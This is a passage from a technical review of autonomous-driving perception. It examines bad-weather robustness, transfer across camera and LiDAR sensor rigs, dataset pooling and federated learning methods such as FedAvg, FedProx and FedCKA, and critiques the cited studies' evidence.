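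Muralidhara and colleagues also tried keeping a separate model for each condition, as some federated systems do. A small network for each dataset reconstructs the incoming image, and the one with the smallest error determines which model to use. This method selected the correct model every time between Cityscapes and ACDC, so neither model lost performance. However, the selection may have depended on the camera or dataset rather than the weather, because the same method could also distinguish real daytime images from simulated ones. Its accuracy was 77% among five conditions in a simulated dataset, where it could not rely on such differences.

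Other recent results also suggest that training on bad-weather data can do little harm to performance in clear weather. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, the model trained with generated weather scored 2.9 points higher on clear images than the one trained on real images from all conditions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which trained a drone detector on a mixture of clear and foggy images, found only a small loss in clear skies. The detector's score still fell from 0.515 in clear conditions to 0.093 in heavy fog. Anand and colleagues did not test their snow-trained detectors in clear weather, so it is unknown whether their method reduces performance there.

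### Clean the data or let the model learn the noise?

Cleaning is attractive because it can work without labelled bad-weather data. *Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023) removes points caused by spray before detection, which lets a detector trained in good weather work in rain without retraining. Training a detector on noisy data takes more preparation, but the detector can then use the surrounding scene to judge whether a doubtful point is real, which it can't do if a filter has already deleted the point.

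*Beyond the Snowflakes* cites a 2022 argument by Vattem and colleagues that detectors can learn to recognise weather noise, which would make snow filters unnecessary. Yang and Bos partly agree, because filtering helped on WADS-3D but not on CADC. They consider filters essential only for high-resolution LiDARs in extreme snow.

The CADC result is weak evidence about learning from noise, because the detectors' training frames had hardly any snowflakes left after filtering. A better test would be to train one detector on filtered scans and another on unfiltered ones, then compare them on the same snowy scenes.

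Filters can also lower scores. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the DROR filter raised the score in heavy snow by 1.3 points but lowered it in dense fog by 4.0. Most of that loss was within 30 metres, where fog produces most of its false points, so the filter may also have deleted parts of real objects. Such filters often do this, according to *LIORNet* (2026), which presents a learned alternative.

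Dehazing is the camera equivalent of a filter, and tries to restore the contrast lost to fog. Its effect on detection varies widely. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) took a detector trained on clear images and ran it on hazy drone images that had been dehazed by different methods. The best method raised mAP by 0.9 points and the worst lowered it by 4.9. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) uses software that estimates the fog's density and then chooses a suitable treatment. It reports better detection in simulated and real fog, especially heavy fog.

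Matching dehazing to the fog makes sense, because dehazing can also damage good images. The drone-detection study cites work by Kumar and Chadha in which dehazing improved detection in fog but caused false alarms in clear images. A car that dehazes every image would face this problem on every clear day, so it needs a reliable way to decide when to dehaze.

*DenoiseCP-Net* (2025) uses one network to detect objects in LiDAR data and label each point as noise or real. It labelled more than 99.7% of both kinds of point correctly in rain, snow and light fog, but in dense fog it mistook nearly 3% of the real points for noise. It would be safer to keep every point and give the detector the noise estimate as an extra value for each one, so that it could still use real points mislabelled as noise.

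## What happens when one model serves vehicles with different sensor rigs?

A carmaker that sells a subcompact, an SUV and a van can train one perception model on pooled recordings from all three. Pooling gives the model more examples of everything, including rare fog and snow, but it mixes data from rigs that record the same street differently. When a model trains and runs on the same sensor layout, the choice of layout changes average precision by up to about ten points on clean data. Running a model on a rig that was missing from its training data can lower it by more than thirty points.

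### Which parts of a detector depend on the rig?

A LiDAR detector learns how many points an object usually has. *MDT3D* (Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette, 2023) compares these counts across four public datasets. The average car has 108 points in nuScenes, 253 in KITTI, 424 in the Chinese dataset ONCE and 530 in Waymo's dataset. Cars in ONCE have more points than cars in KITTI, even though ONCE's LiDAR has 40 beams and KITTI's has 64, because they are closer to the sensor in narrow city streets. The relative gap is wider for pedestrians, who average 155 points in KITTI and 12 in nuScenes.

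The detector also learns shapes from one viewpoint. A LiDAR on the roof hits the bonnets and roofs of nearby cars, while one in the bumper hits mostly their sides and rear ends.

A camera detector has to work out distance from a flat image, and one clue is where an object touches the road. For a level camera on a flat road, a point on the ground that appears v pixels below the horizon is at the distance

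z = f·h/v

where f is the focal length in pixels and h is the height of the camera. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, use a general version of this formula that also covers tilted cameras. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.6 metres above the road, tyres that touch the road 32 pixels below the horizon are 50 metres away. If the camera is only 1.1 metres up, the same 32 pixels mean 34 metres. A model that has learned the first relationship would place the car 16 metres too far away.

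The field of view also affects an object's size in the image, which is another clue to its distance. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, widening the view from 65 to 90 degrees shortens the focal length from about 1,005 to 640 pixels. A car 50 metres away then looks as small as one 78 metres away did before. Multi-camera detectors usually receive each camera's position and focal length as an input, but training on a single rig does little to teach them how to adjust when these values change.

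### The same scenes through 14 camera rigs

In June 2026, researchers at Porsche and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology published a benchmark that changes only the cameras. For *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, they recorded the movements of all traffic in 115 simulated 30-second scenes, then replayed each scene for 14 camera rigs. Nine are distinct designs for SUVs, sports cars, a fire engine and a lorry, with four to ten cameras each. The other five are variants of the first SUV rig, which has eight cameras with a 65-degree view. Each variant changes one thing: the cameras' positions, directions, field of view (to 90 degrees) or number (to six or ten).

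Researchers trained four camera detectors on one rig at a time and tested them on the others. BEVDet, BEVFusion and PETR failed almost completely when the field of view was one missing from the training data. The fourth detector, Fast-BEV, had similar drops on the fire engine and lorry rigs, as did PETR. BEVDet and BEVFusion transferred better after training on a rig whose cameras differed more from each other.

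The researchers also trained BEVFusion on a mixture of six rigs. Each rig contributed different scenes, so the mixture was no larger than the dataset for a single rig. On three rigs outside the mixture, the mixed model scored 38%, 71% and 48% lower than models trained on those rigs. Mixing improved the average result on rigs not used in training, but the best models trained on a single rig still transferred better.

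These percentages come from very low scores. On their own rigs, the detectors averaged an mAP of 16.3 for BEVFusion, 15.5 for BEVDet, 14.9 for PETR and 9.0 for Fast-BEV. For a model that scores 16 on its own rig, a gap of 71% is a loss of about 11 points. The benchmark has only 80 scenes for training and validation, compared with 850 in nuScenes, and its nine classes include traffic lights and signs up to 80 metres away. A better-trained detector might lose less accuracy on a new rig, or it might lose more because it had adapted more closely to the old one. The benchmark is strong evidence that a change in camera geometry alone can severely degrade a detector, but it gives little indication of how much accuracy a production model would lose.

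### Measuring the distance between two rigs

The same group proposed a number, the Rig Contrastive Distance, to estimate how hard it is to move a model from one rig to another. It needs only the cameras' calibration data, so a carmaker could calculate it before recording anything. Software first pairs each camera on rig A with one on rig B so that the total difference is as small as possible. The difference within a pair is

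C = λ_t·Δt + λ_r·Δr + λ_f·Δf

where Δt, Δr and Δf are the differences in position, direction and field of view, and each λ is a weight. The distance between the rigs is then

RigCD = α·(mean of C) + (1 − α)·|N_A − N_B|/max(N_A, N_B)

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of cameras and α sets the balance between the two parts. For rigs with eight and six cameras, the fraction at the end is 2/8, or 0.25.

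The researchers fitted the formula's weights to results from the SUV variants, then checked whether it ranked the other rigs correctly. The rank correlation between distance and lost accuracy was 0.72 for BEVDet, 0.73 for BEVFusion and 0.80 for PETR, but only 0.10 for Fast-BEV.

They conclude from the weights that camera position matters most. That conclusion is doubtful, because the weights multiply quantities in different units. If the formula uses metres and degrees, moving BEVDet's cameras by half a metre adds 1.2 to C, while widening their view by 25 degrees adds 5.7. Leaving out one term at a time is a better test. Without the field of view, BEVDet's correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.33, but without position it rose slightly, to 0.74. PETR's correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.22 without position and hardly changed without the field of view.

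The formula can therefore help a developer choose which existing model to start from. It predicts the order of the losses much better than their size. Because it compares only two rigs at a time, it can't predict how well a model trained on a mixture of rigs will perform.

### From an SUV to a subcompact

The choice of detector matters a great deal. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025), mostly from Mercedes-Benz, simulated an SUV and a subcompact with the same six cameras. The subcompact's cameras were 50 centimetres lower and closer together, the kind of change carmakers face routinely. Both rigs recorded the same 850 scenes. The table shows mAP on the subcompact.

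| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images redrawn for the subcompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |

StreamPETR lost two thirds of its score, while BEVFormer lost a sixth. BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid and uses the camera calibration to find the image area that matches each cell, so the calculation adjusts when a camera moves. StreamPETR and PETR start with guesses about where objects are and refine them in learned steps, which Embacher and colleagues think adapt too closely to the original cameras. The Porsche benchmark did not include BEVFormer, so it is unknown whether its design also limits the loss when the field of view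 changes.

The last column gives results for a way to reuse old recordings. For each scene, software built a 3D model of the street from the SUV's images and rendered what the subcompact's cameras would have recorded. The existing labels still apply because the objects haven't moved. The conversion reduced the average loss from 18.5 points to 7.8. At about an hour and a half per scene, converting the 700 training scenes would take roughly 1,000 hours of computing.

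BEVDet gained almost nothing from training on the redrawn images, probably because the redrawing introduced flaws. When the software redrew the SUV's images from their original viewpoint, a BEVDet trained on them scored 24.6 on unaltered SUV images from the simulator, compared with 44.2 for one trained on the originals. Bad weather would make this method harder to use, since the software would also have to redraw fog at the right density and keep drops on the lens at the same position in the image.

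Kuang and colleagues combine redrawn images with more explicit information about the cameras. Their network scales image features by 1/f², where f is the focal length, because doubling the focal length makes an object cover four times as many pixels. The network also receives the distance to the ground at each pixel, how fast that distance grows from row to row, and the direction and position of each pixel's line of sight. They report large gains on new rigs for the detectors BEVDepth, BEVFormer and PETR, which work in quite different ways.

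### A taxi and a bus on Japanese roads

The best evidence from real vehicles comes from the Japanese company TIER IV. *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025) compares the LiDAR rigs on a taxi and a bus. The taxi has a 128-beam LiDAR on the roof and several 16-beam ones around the body. The bus has 40-beam and 64-beam LiDARs at the front, rear and front corners, because a single roof sensor would miss too much beside such a tall, boxy vehicle. The study used about 21,000 taxi frames and 13,000 bus frames, all recorded on urban and suburban roads in Japan and annotated with the same rules and five classes.

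A CenterPoint detector trained only on bus recordings scored 62.0 mAP on the bus. The table gives the scores of models also trained on taxi recordings, on the same test.

| Training | mAP | Car | Truck | Bus | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 45.0 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| Taxi, then 10% of bus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 46.7 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Taxi, then all bus data | 64.6 | 74.6 | 45.9 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 64.6 |
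| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 45.5 | 86.6 | 51.2 | 63.9 |
| Both together, then bus data (all layers) | 65.1 | 75.7 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Both together, then bus data (middle layers) | 65.6 | 75.5 | 46.4 | 89.5 | 54.0 | 62.6 |

For the bus, training on both datasets scored 2.5 points higher than training on bus data alone, and fine-tuning the resulting model on bus data added another 1.1. The taxi's score also rose, from 58.6 with its own data to 63.3 with both datasets and 64.7 after fine-tuning on taxi data.

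The taxi model scored poorly on the bus rig mostly because of one class, buses. It averaged 57.2 on the other four classes, only 1.7 points below the pooled model. The rig may not be the main reason for its poor score on buses. Adding the bus vehicle's recordings also raised the AP for buses on the taxi's own rig, from 49.7 to 66.4, which suggests that the taxi data had too few buses or too little variety among them. The gain from pooling seems to come partly from more examples of a rare class, which a carmaker could get without changing the sensors.

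Pedestrian detection got slightly worse. On the bus rig, the taxi-only model had an AP of 65.0 for pedestrians, even though it was by far the worst overall, and the model with the best mAP had 62.6. Tanaka and colleagues give one score for each kind of training, so a two-point difference could be chance. But pooling also lowered the pedestrian score on the taxi, from 67.6 to 65.5, and an operator would want to understand why before choosing the model with the highest average.

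A model can adapt to a new rig with little labelled data. The taxi model, fine-tuned on a tenth of the bus data, performed nearly as well as the model trained on all of it. Pseudo-labels didn't work as a substitute. When the taxi model learned from a larger model's labels for the bus recordings, its score fell from 53.1 to 52.0, with the biggest drop for pedestrians.

The study also tested which layers to fine-tune. CenterPoint's encoder turns groups of points into features, its backbone and neck combine these into larger shapes, and its head outputs the boxes. Updating only the backbone and neck gave the best results on both vehicles, but the advantage over updating all layers was only about half a point. Updating only the head lowered the bus score from 64.5 to 63.2. These results make sense because the viewpoint differs between the rigs but the object classes and labelling rules don't.

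### Why pooling public datasets has often failed

Tanaka and colleagues contrast their result with *MDT3D*, which they cite as evidence that a pooled model does worse on each dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone. The *MDT3D* experiment doesn't show this, because its pooled model was trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on just one of those three, which the table shows for CenterPoint.

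| Test dataset | Trained on the test dataset | Best model trained on one other dataset | Trained on the three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 47.4 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| ONCE | 60.2 | 28.8 | 38.2 |
| nuScenes | 18.4 | 7.2 | 11.0 |
| Waymo | 40.2 | 13.0 | 6.4 |

Pooling helped on two unfamiliar datasets and hurt on the other two. Most of the large gain on ONCE came from an extra step that copied objects from one dataset into scans from another. Without that step, the pooled model scored between 28.6 and 30.0, about the same as a model trained on Waymo alone.

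Other studies tested pooled models on the datasets they were trained on. *Uni3D* (2023) found that simply merging Waymo, nuScenes and KITTI worked poorly, and proposed giving the network separate output layers for each dataset. *Uni²Det* (2024) reports that this design could still score lower on Waymo when trained on both Waymo and nuScenes than when trained on Waymo alone. But it also reports gains from pooling with a design that shares one set of output layers across datasets.

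Differences in labelling rules are a likely cause. Waymo puts cars, trucks and buses in one vehicle class, while ONCE separates them. ONCE's cyclist boxes cover only the bicycle, but KITTI's include the rider, so the average cyclist box is 1.3 metres tall in ONCE and 1.7 metres in KITTI. If a detector learned ONCE's average box and placed it perfectly on an average KITTI cyclist, the overlap would be about 0.54, barely above the required 0.5. A model trained on both datasets receives both kinds of box for nearly identical points. It might learn a compromise that fits neither dataset, or learn to recognise each LiDAR's point pattern and apply the labelling rule that goes with it. Camera datasets have similar conflicts. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025) gives the example of nuImages, whose "police vehicle" class includes vehicles that Cityscapes would label as cars or motorcycles.

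Car sizes also differ between datasets. The average car is 3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5 metres in KITTI's German suburbs and 4.6 × 2.1 × 1.7 metres in Waymo's American cities. A KITTI-sized box centred on a Waymo-sized car and aligned with it has an overlap of only 0.57, below the usual threshold of 0.7. A detector could therefore find every car and still score very badly because of the size difference alone.

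Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UniFlow*, pooled three LiDAR datasets to train models that estimate how each point moves between scans, a task that doesn't use class labels. Pooling improved on the best earlier results by 35.2% on nuScenes and 5.1% on Waymo, although one of three models did slightly worse on the third dataset, Argoverse 2. They suggest that conflicting class definitions may explain why detection doesn't benefit in the same way. The comparison can't prove this, because estimating motion may also depend less on the sensor. In their tests, the speeds of the objects in the training data mattered more than the density of the points.

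TIER IV avoided most of these problems by using data from one country and one set of labelling rules. Its pooled model also had more frames than either single-rig model and was tested only on rigs it had trained on. The Porsche mixture had no extra frames, and the model trained on it was tested on new rigs, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### LiDAR positions the model has never seen

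The sensor placement track of *The RoboSense Challenge*, a 2025 competition, tested the harder case, in which a detector has to work on a new rig without retraining. Teams received simulated LiDAR scans from four known placements, and the organisers tested the teams' detectors on six others. The baseline, a LiDAR-only version of BEVFusion, scored 60.5 mAP, and the winner scored 78.4. One team measured how much the new placements lowered scores. The baseline scored 87.9 when the placement stayed fixed and 63.0 when it varied, while the team's own detector scored 90.4 and 74.6.

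Malić, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2025), who describe the winning entry in *GBlobs*, argue that ordinary detectors take a "geometric shortcut". The network receives each point's coordinates relative to the car, so it can learn where objects usually appear instead of what they look like. This works well until a new sensor placement changes where the points fall.

GBlobs replaces these coordinates with a description of each small group of neighbouring points, consisting of their mean position μ and their covariance

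Σ = (1/N)·Σᵢ(pᵢ − μ)(pᵢ − μ)ᵀ

where N is the number of points in the group and pᵢ is the position of each one. The covariance describes how far the points spread in each direction. For points on a pedestrian's leg, the spread is mostly vertical, and for points on the road it is mostly horizontal. Moving the whole group leaves the covariance unchanged, so the network has to rely more on shape.

GBlobs needs at least three points close together, so it suits distant objects poorly. On the known sensor placements, it was better than ordinary coordinates only up to about 28 metres. The winning entry therefore used GBlobs within 30 metres and an ordinary detector beyond that.

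It is unclear how much of the 18-point improvement came from GBlobs, because Malić and colleagues published a breakdown only for the known placements. There, GBlobs raised the score from 87.9 to 89.6, and running the detector on several rotated, flipped and rescaled copies of each scan raised it to 90.7. Malić and colleagues expect GBlobs to help more on new placements. This is consistent with the original *GBlobs* (2025) paper, which found that the method performs as well as ordinary coordinates on familiar datasets and much better on unfamiliar ones.

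But the winning entry also merged ten consecutive scans. Merging scans raised another team's score from 60.5 to 72.9, and training on a mixture of placements then added only 1.4 points. Much of the damage from a new placement may therefore come from gaps in the point cloud, which a moving car can partly fill by combining scans.

### One shared model or one for each rig?

Pooling data from different rigs is a good choice when all the fleet's rigs appear in the training data and the labels follow one set of rules. It helps most with object classes that one type of vehicle rarely records. Recordings from different companies or countries may lower the model's score unless their classes and box sizes are reconciled first.

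A separate model for each rig is worth considering when a fleet has only a few rigs and some labelled data from each. TIER IV's results favour fine-tuning a copy of a pooled model for each vehicle over training each model from scratch. Fine-tuning gained 1.1 points on the bus and 1.4 on the taxi. However, engineers then have to test, store and update every copy separately, which is manageable for a taxi and a bus but perhaps not for a carmaker with twenty combinations of body and sensors.

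A new vehicle has no recordings at first, so its developer has to rely on redrawn images or on a detector that depends less on the rig. *UniFlow* used a simpler method that may also help detectors, randomly shifting training scans up or down and deleting some of the beams. Labelling a small set of recordings from the new vehicle should still be an early priority, given how well training on a tenth of the bus data worked.

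Fine-tuning for a rig could also undo what a model has learned about weather. The Porsche, Mercedes-Benz and TIER IV studies don't report separate scores for bad weather, so we can't tell from them whether this happened. Suppose a company's taxis have recorded two winters and its new buses only one dry summer. A model trained on both sets of recordings would learn about snow from the taxis, but fine-tuning it on the bus recordings might make it forget snow, much as Muralidhara and colleagues' camera model forgot clear weather. Keeping the taxis' winter frames in the fine-tuning data would reduce the risk, and testing the bus in snow would show whether that was enough.

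## What happens when each vehicle trains on its own weather and sensors?

Pooling recordings from a taxi and a bus means uploading them all, while in federated learning the vehicles upload only model updates. *FedCKA* (Verhoog, Ünal and Caesar, 2026) estimated that five clients would upload 25 gigabytes of models over a whole training run, compared with about 292 gigabytes of camera and LiDAR data. But with federated learning, nobody at the server can look at a recording to check whether it shows a snowstorm or a dirty sensor.

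### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems for vehicles use federated averaging, or FedAvg. In each round, as Chellapandi and colleagues describe it, every vehicle trains the shared model on its own labelled recordings, often in several passes (epochs). It then returns the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, sometimes with a little random noise added to protect privacy. The server averages them before the next round:

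w = Σ (n_k/n)·w_k

where w_k stands for the parameters from vehicle k, n_k is the number of frames it trained on, and n is the total for all vehicles. A vehicle with twice as many frames therefore counts twice as much.

### Why different data pull the model apart

*Sense4FL* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that if every vehicle took one small training step before each average, training would be equivalent to central training. But sending the model after every step would use too much bandwidth, so vehicles take many steps between averages, and each model moves toward whatever suits its own data.

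Suppose a model has a single parameter, w. A clear-weather vehicle's error is w², and a snow vehicle's error is 9(w − 10)², which grows faster as w moves away from its best value. The total error is lowest at w = 9, where it is 90. If both vehicles have equal amounts of data and train until they stop improving, they return 0 and 10. Averaging these gives w = 5, with a total error of 250. Another round doesn't help, because the vehicles return 0 and 10 again. Real vehicles stop training much earlier, which makes this "client drift" milder.

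FedProx, a variant of FedAvg, adds a penalty to each vehicle's training error:

(μ/2)·‖w − w_shared‖²

The penalty grows with the distance between the vehicle's parameters and the shared model's, and μ sets its strength. With μ = 18, the example settles at about 8.3 instead of 5. Progress is also slower, with the first round reaching only 2.5 from a start of 0.

FedProx doesn't change how much each vehicle counts in the average. If snow vehicles have few frames, the shared model still mostly suits clear weather, and the penalty keeps the snow vehicles' own models close to it. Results on driving data are mixed. Cherukuri and colleagues found that FedProx scored at most half a point higher than FedAvg in their main comparison. In *AutoFed*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) report an average precision of 58 for FedProx and 68 for FedAvg.

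### Five snow vehicles in a fleet of a hundred

Suppose 95 vehicles have 1,000 clear frames each and five have 400 snow frames each. The snow vehicles supply 2,000 of the 97,000 frames, so they get 2.1% of the weight in the average. If the server halves their weight because their data look poor, their share drops to 1.0%.

Their share can also vary from round to round. If the server picks ten vehicles at random each time, 58% of the rounds will include no snow vehicle. A test on the whole fleet's data would hardly reveal a problem in snow. If AP in snow fell from 50 to 30, a fleet score that weighted each condition by its number of frames would fall by only 0.4 points.

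Halving the vehicle's weight makes sense if its data are poor because mud covers the LiDAR, but it is a mistake if they are poor because of snow that no other vehicle has recorded. The server can't easily tell these cases apart, since both vehicles might report high training errors and send back models unlike the rest. Both problems can also occur together, as when ice covers the sensor during a snowstorm.

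### One model for all weather or one for each?

In September 2025, Cherukuri and colleagues published a broad test of federated camera detection. They simulated the fleet with Flower, a federated learning framework. For the weather test, they randomly split the BDD100K images for each kind of weather into five parts of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and used the 20% part as the test set. They compared YOLOv8 detectors trained on a single kind of weather with one trained on all five kinds. The scores are mAP.

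| Test weather | Trained on that weather | Trained on all weathers | Effect of mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64.9 | 61.8 | −3.1 |
| Overcast | 65.5 | 62.1 | −3.4 |
| Cloudy | 63.9 | 63.7 | −0.2 |
| Rain | 59.0 | 59.1 | +0.1 |
| Snow | 63.6 | 57.9 | −5.7 |

Cherukuri and colleagues call the mixed case "cross-domain", but the mixture includes the weather used in the test. The results therefore don't show how well a detector works in weather that is missing from its training data. But they suggest that a detector can do badly in snow even when it was trained on data that include snow.

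The rarity of some weather in the data can't fully explain these results. Rainy images are about as rare as snowy ones, yet mixing did no harm in rain, and the clear-weather score fell although most of the images are clear. Lighting doesn't explain the difference between rain and snow either, because both groups have similar shares of night scenes. It may explain the overcast result, since nearly all the overcast images show daylight. In the same study, a YOLOv8 model trained on daytime images scored 62.5 by day and 51.3 at night. The snowy images may also come from fewer places, which would have given the snow model an advantage on familiar streets.

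The group ran each experiment only once, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to interpret. The gap in snow is probably too large to be chance. When Verhoog and colleagues ran their own experiments three times, the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 1.4 points, though they used a different detector and dataset. There were also about 8,500 clear test images but only 1,260 snowy ones.

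### Are poor images better than none?

Cherukuri and colleagues also gave some clients lower-resolution images. They divided BDD100K among eight clients, and the two largest held 75% of the labelled cars. The shared model scored 66.3 when those two trained on images 960 pixels wide and the others on images 640 pixels wide, but 57.4 when the two largest trained on images only 320 pixels wide.

In a separate test, the two largest clients dropped out completely, and the score was 47.8. Including their low-resolution images therefore raised the score by almost ten points. This is limited support for keeping imperfect data, because shrinking an image removes detail evenly and leaves the labels correct, whereas mud or snow can hide objects from both the camera and the annotator.

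The smaller effects are harder to believe. The two smallest clients held only 1.6% of the cars, yet giving them 960-pixel images apparently raised the shared model's score to 64.0, compared with 61.5 for the best detector when every client used 640-pixel images. Chance or some other difference between the tests seems a more likely cause than such a small amount of sharper data.

### Does federated training match central training?

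Cherukuri and colleagues conclude that federated training can match or beat central training. With YOLOv8, FedAvg scored 87.5 on KITTI, compared with 81.6 for the centrally trained model. FedAvg also scored higher on nuScenes (60.6 versus 56.3) and slightly higher on BDD100K (61.5 versus 61.4).

The comparison was unequal because the central model made 10 passes over the data, while each federated client made 30, with 3 in each of 10 rounds. The extra training could explain the federated model's whole advantage. A fair test would give both the same number of passes, or train both until they stop improving.

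Conditions in the simulation were also easier than they would be in a real fleet. The clients ran one after another on a powerful data-centre processor, and the group did not model bandwidth or delays. When the server stopped waiting for slow clients, YOLOv8's score on BDD100K dropped from 61.5 to 45.7 because the fast clients dominated the average.

Verhoog and colleagues got a very different result when they divided nuScenes by place, time of day and weather. Their detector combines camera and LiDAR data. The table gives mAP on each client's own conditions.

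| Client | Training scenes | Own data only | FedAvg | FedCKA | Central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, day, clear | 265 | 58 | 28 | 59 | 61 |
| Boston, day, rain | 125 | 47 | 27 | 55 | 61 |
| Singapore, day | 226 | 59 | 34 | 61 | 72 |
| Singapore, night, clear | 71 | 14 | 28 | 53 | 60 |
| Singapore, night, rain | 13 | 1 | 20 | 41 | 58 |
| Average, by test scenes | | 52 | 30 | 58 | 65 |

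With FedAvg, the rainy-night client had 1.9% of the weight, almost the same as the snow vehicles in the example. It still gained 19 points from the shared model, because its 13 scenes were far too few to train a detector. The three clients with the most data would have done much better training alone.

### Keeping some layers in the vehicle

FedCKA, the method Verhoog and colleagues propose, shares only part of each model. After local training, a client runs ten of its own samples through both the previous shared model and its new one. For each layer, it builds a table, K for one model and L for the other, of how similar the layer's outputs are for every pair of inputs. It then compares the tables:

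CKA = HSIC(K, L)/√(HSIC(K, K)·HSIC(L, L))

HSIC is a statistical measure of how closely two such tables agree. A CKA of 1 means the layer still relates the inputs to one another in the same way, and 0 means it no longer does. Each vehicle withholds layers that score below 0.25 for that round. The server averages each layer across only the vehicles that shared it.

On average, the clients shared all but 3.5% of their parameters. The unshared parameters were often in the layers that rescale signals and in those that combine camera and LiDAR data. The layers that output bounding boxes were mostly shared, which may help a client detect classes it has rarely recorded.

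FedCKA was the only federated method tested that beat training alone for all five clients. Its gain on rainy nights is uncertain because the rainy-night test had only three scenes and lacked six of the ten object classes. The nuScenes detection score also counts errors in the boxes' position and size. By that score, the clear-night client's model did slightly better on rainy nights than the rainy-night client's own model (53 against 50), so the darkness may have mattered more than the rain.

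FedAvg's low scores may also be weak evidence of how it would perform with other detectors. Holding back just 0.7% of the parameters raised the average detection score from 37 to 60, so a few layers apparently caused most of the conflict.

FedCKA can't distinguish a faulty sensor from hard weather, but confusing them does less harm than it would if the server rejected whole clients. A vehicle that trains in snow can keep its unusual layers local and still share the others. If a vehicle has a muddy LiDAR, much of the mud's effect might stay in its local layers, but those layers would no longer fit the sensor's data once someone cleaned it. Verhoog and colleagues left sensor differences and unreliable clients to future work and assumed that every client has good labels.

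Each of their clients also stays in one set of conditions, whereas a real car drives in sun one week and snow the next. It would need several sets of local layers and a way to choose among them. Another option is to train one model per group of similar data, so a car could contribute its snow frames to one model and its clear frames to another. Verhoog and colleagues suggest using CKA scores to form the groups but have not tested this. Cherukuri and colleagues' snow model is some evidence that grouping could help.

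### AutoFed's answer to missing labels and sensors

AutoFed, a three-part system from 2023, was an early attempt to handle several of these differences at once. Zheng and colleagues divided LiDAR and radar recordings from Oxford among 20 clients, with 2,000 samples each.

The first deals with missing labels. When the detector's estimated probability of a vehicle exceeds a threshold but there is no label, AutoFed assumes the annotator missed the vehicle and drops the usual penalty for reporting it. This could protect a correct detection of a car that fog hid from the annotator. But a cloud of spray can also look like a vehicle, and AutoFed would stop penalising that false alarm too. The results are sensitive to the threshold. Average precision peaked at 73 with a threshold of 0.1 and fell to almost zero at 0.3.

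When a sensor is missing, AutoFed fills in its data with an autoencoder, a network that estimates the radar data from the LiDAR data or the reverse. Average precision was 71 with both sensors, 57 without radar and 12 without LiDAR. AutoFed fills in data only when a sensor supplies none, so it would not correct a LiDAR scan full of snow or weakened by mud.

The third part selects clients after each round. The server measures the distances between the clients' parameters and keeps the 40% of clients whose parameters are closest together. In a trial with 40 clients that differed in weather, labels and sensors, this raised AP from about 50 to 60. In a later test, removing the selection step lowered AP from 73 to 54, much more than removing either of the other parts. The drop to 54 is odd because plain FedAvg, which has none of the three parts, scored 68 in the main comparison.

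Selecting clients by similarity can't distinguish a fault from a rare condition. In the fleet of 100 vehicles, the server would keep 40 each round, and the 95 clear-weather vehicles could fill all 40 places every time. The model's score would level off even if the server kept leaving out the same clients, so the levelling off that Zheng and colleagues cite doesn't prove their claim that the model learned from all clients, including unusual ones.

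They also tested the finished model in simulated weather. AP fell from 71 to 65 in fog and to 63 in rain and snow. The fog was dense, with an extinction coefficient of 0.05 per metre, but most vehicles in the recordings were close to the car, where fog is less of a problem. The small loss is therefore weak evidence that client selection preserved what the model had learned about bad weather.

### Choosing vehicles by their routes

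*Sense4FL* chooses vehicles before they finish recording. Ma and colleagues reason that a vehicle's data depend on its route, so the server should predict where each vehicle will go and what it will encounter there. For each vehicle v, they compare the expected mix of object classes with the mix in the whole region:

D_v = Σ |p_v,i − p_i|

where p_v,i is the share of class i in the vehicle's data and p_i is its share in the region. Suppose 80% of the objects in a region are cars and 20% are pedestrians. A vehicle on a ring road expects 95% cars, and one in a shopping street expects 65%. Each has a D of 0.3, but if they record equal numbers of objects, their combined data match the region exactly.

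Ma and colleagues derive an upper limit on the training error that depends on both the individual differences and the combined one. The more training steps vehicles take between averages, the more the individual differences matter, because each model has more time to drift. The proof assumes a simpler error function than neural networks have.

The server first picks the vehicles with the smallest individual differences, then swaps some of them for others if this improves the combined mix. It also estimates whether each vehicle can train and upload its model within 30 seconds. In 15 traffic simulations with camera images from Singapore, choosing about 10 of 100 vehicles this way gave better detection on average than choosing them at random, by the number of streets they covered, or by their chance of a successful upload.

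This method can't distinguish a faulty sensor from bad weather, because it takes neither into account. It treats a car with a clean camera and one with a cracked lens the same if they take the same route. It can give extra weight to dangerous places such as school zones, and a developer could use the same mechanism for streets where it is snowing. That would keep rare weather from being neglected, but would also give extra weight to data from any broken sensors on those streets.

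### Weighting vehicles by the quality of their data

Much of the 2026 work on weighting clients by quality uses medical images. *Smart Split-Federated Learning over Noisy Channels for Embryo Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that the two popular ways of averaging clients' models, equally or by amount of data, ignore the models' quality. It instead gives less weight to clients with higher losses (training errors).

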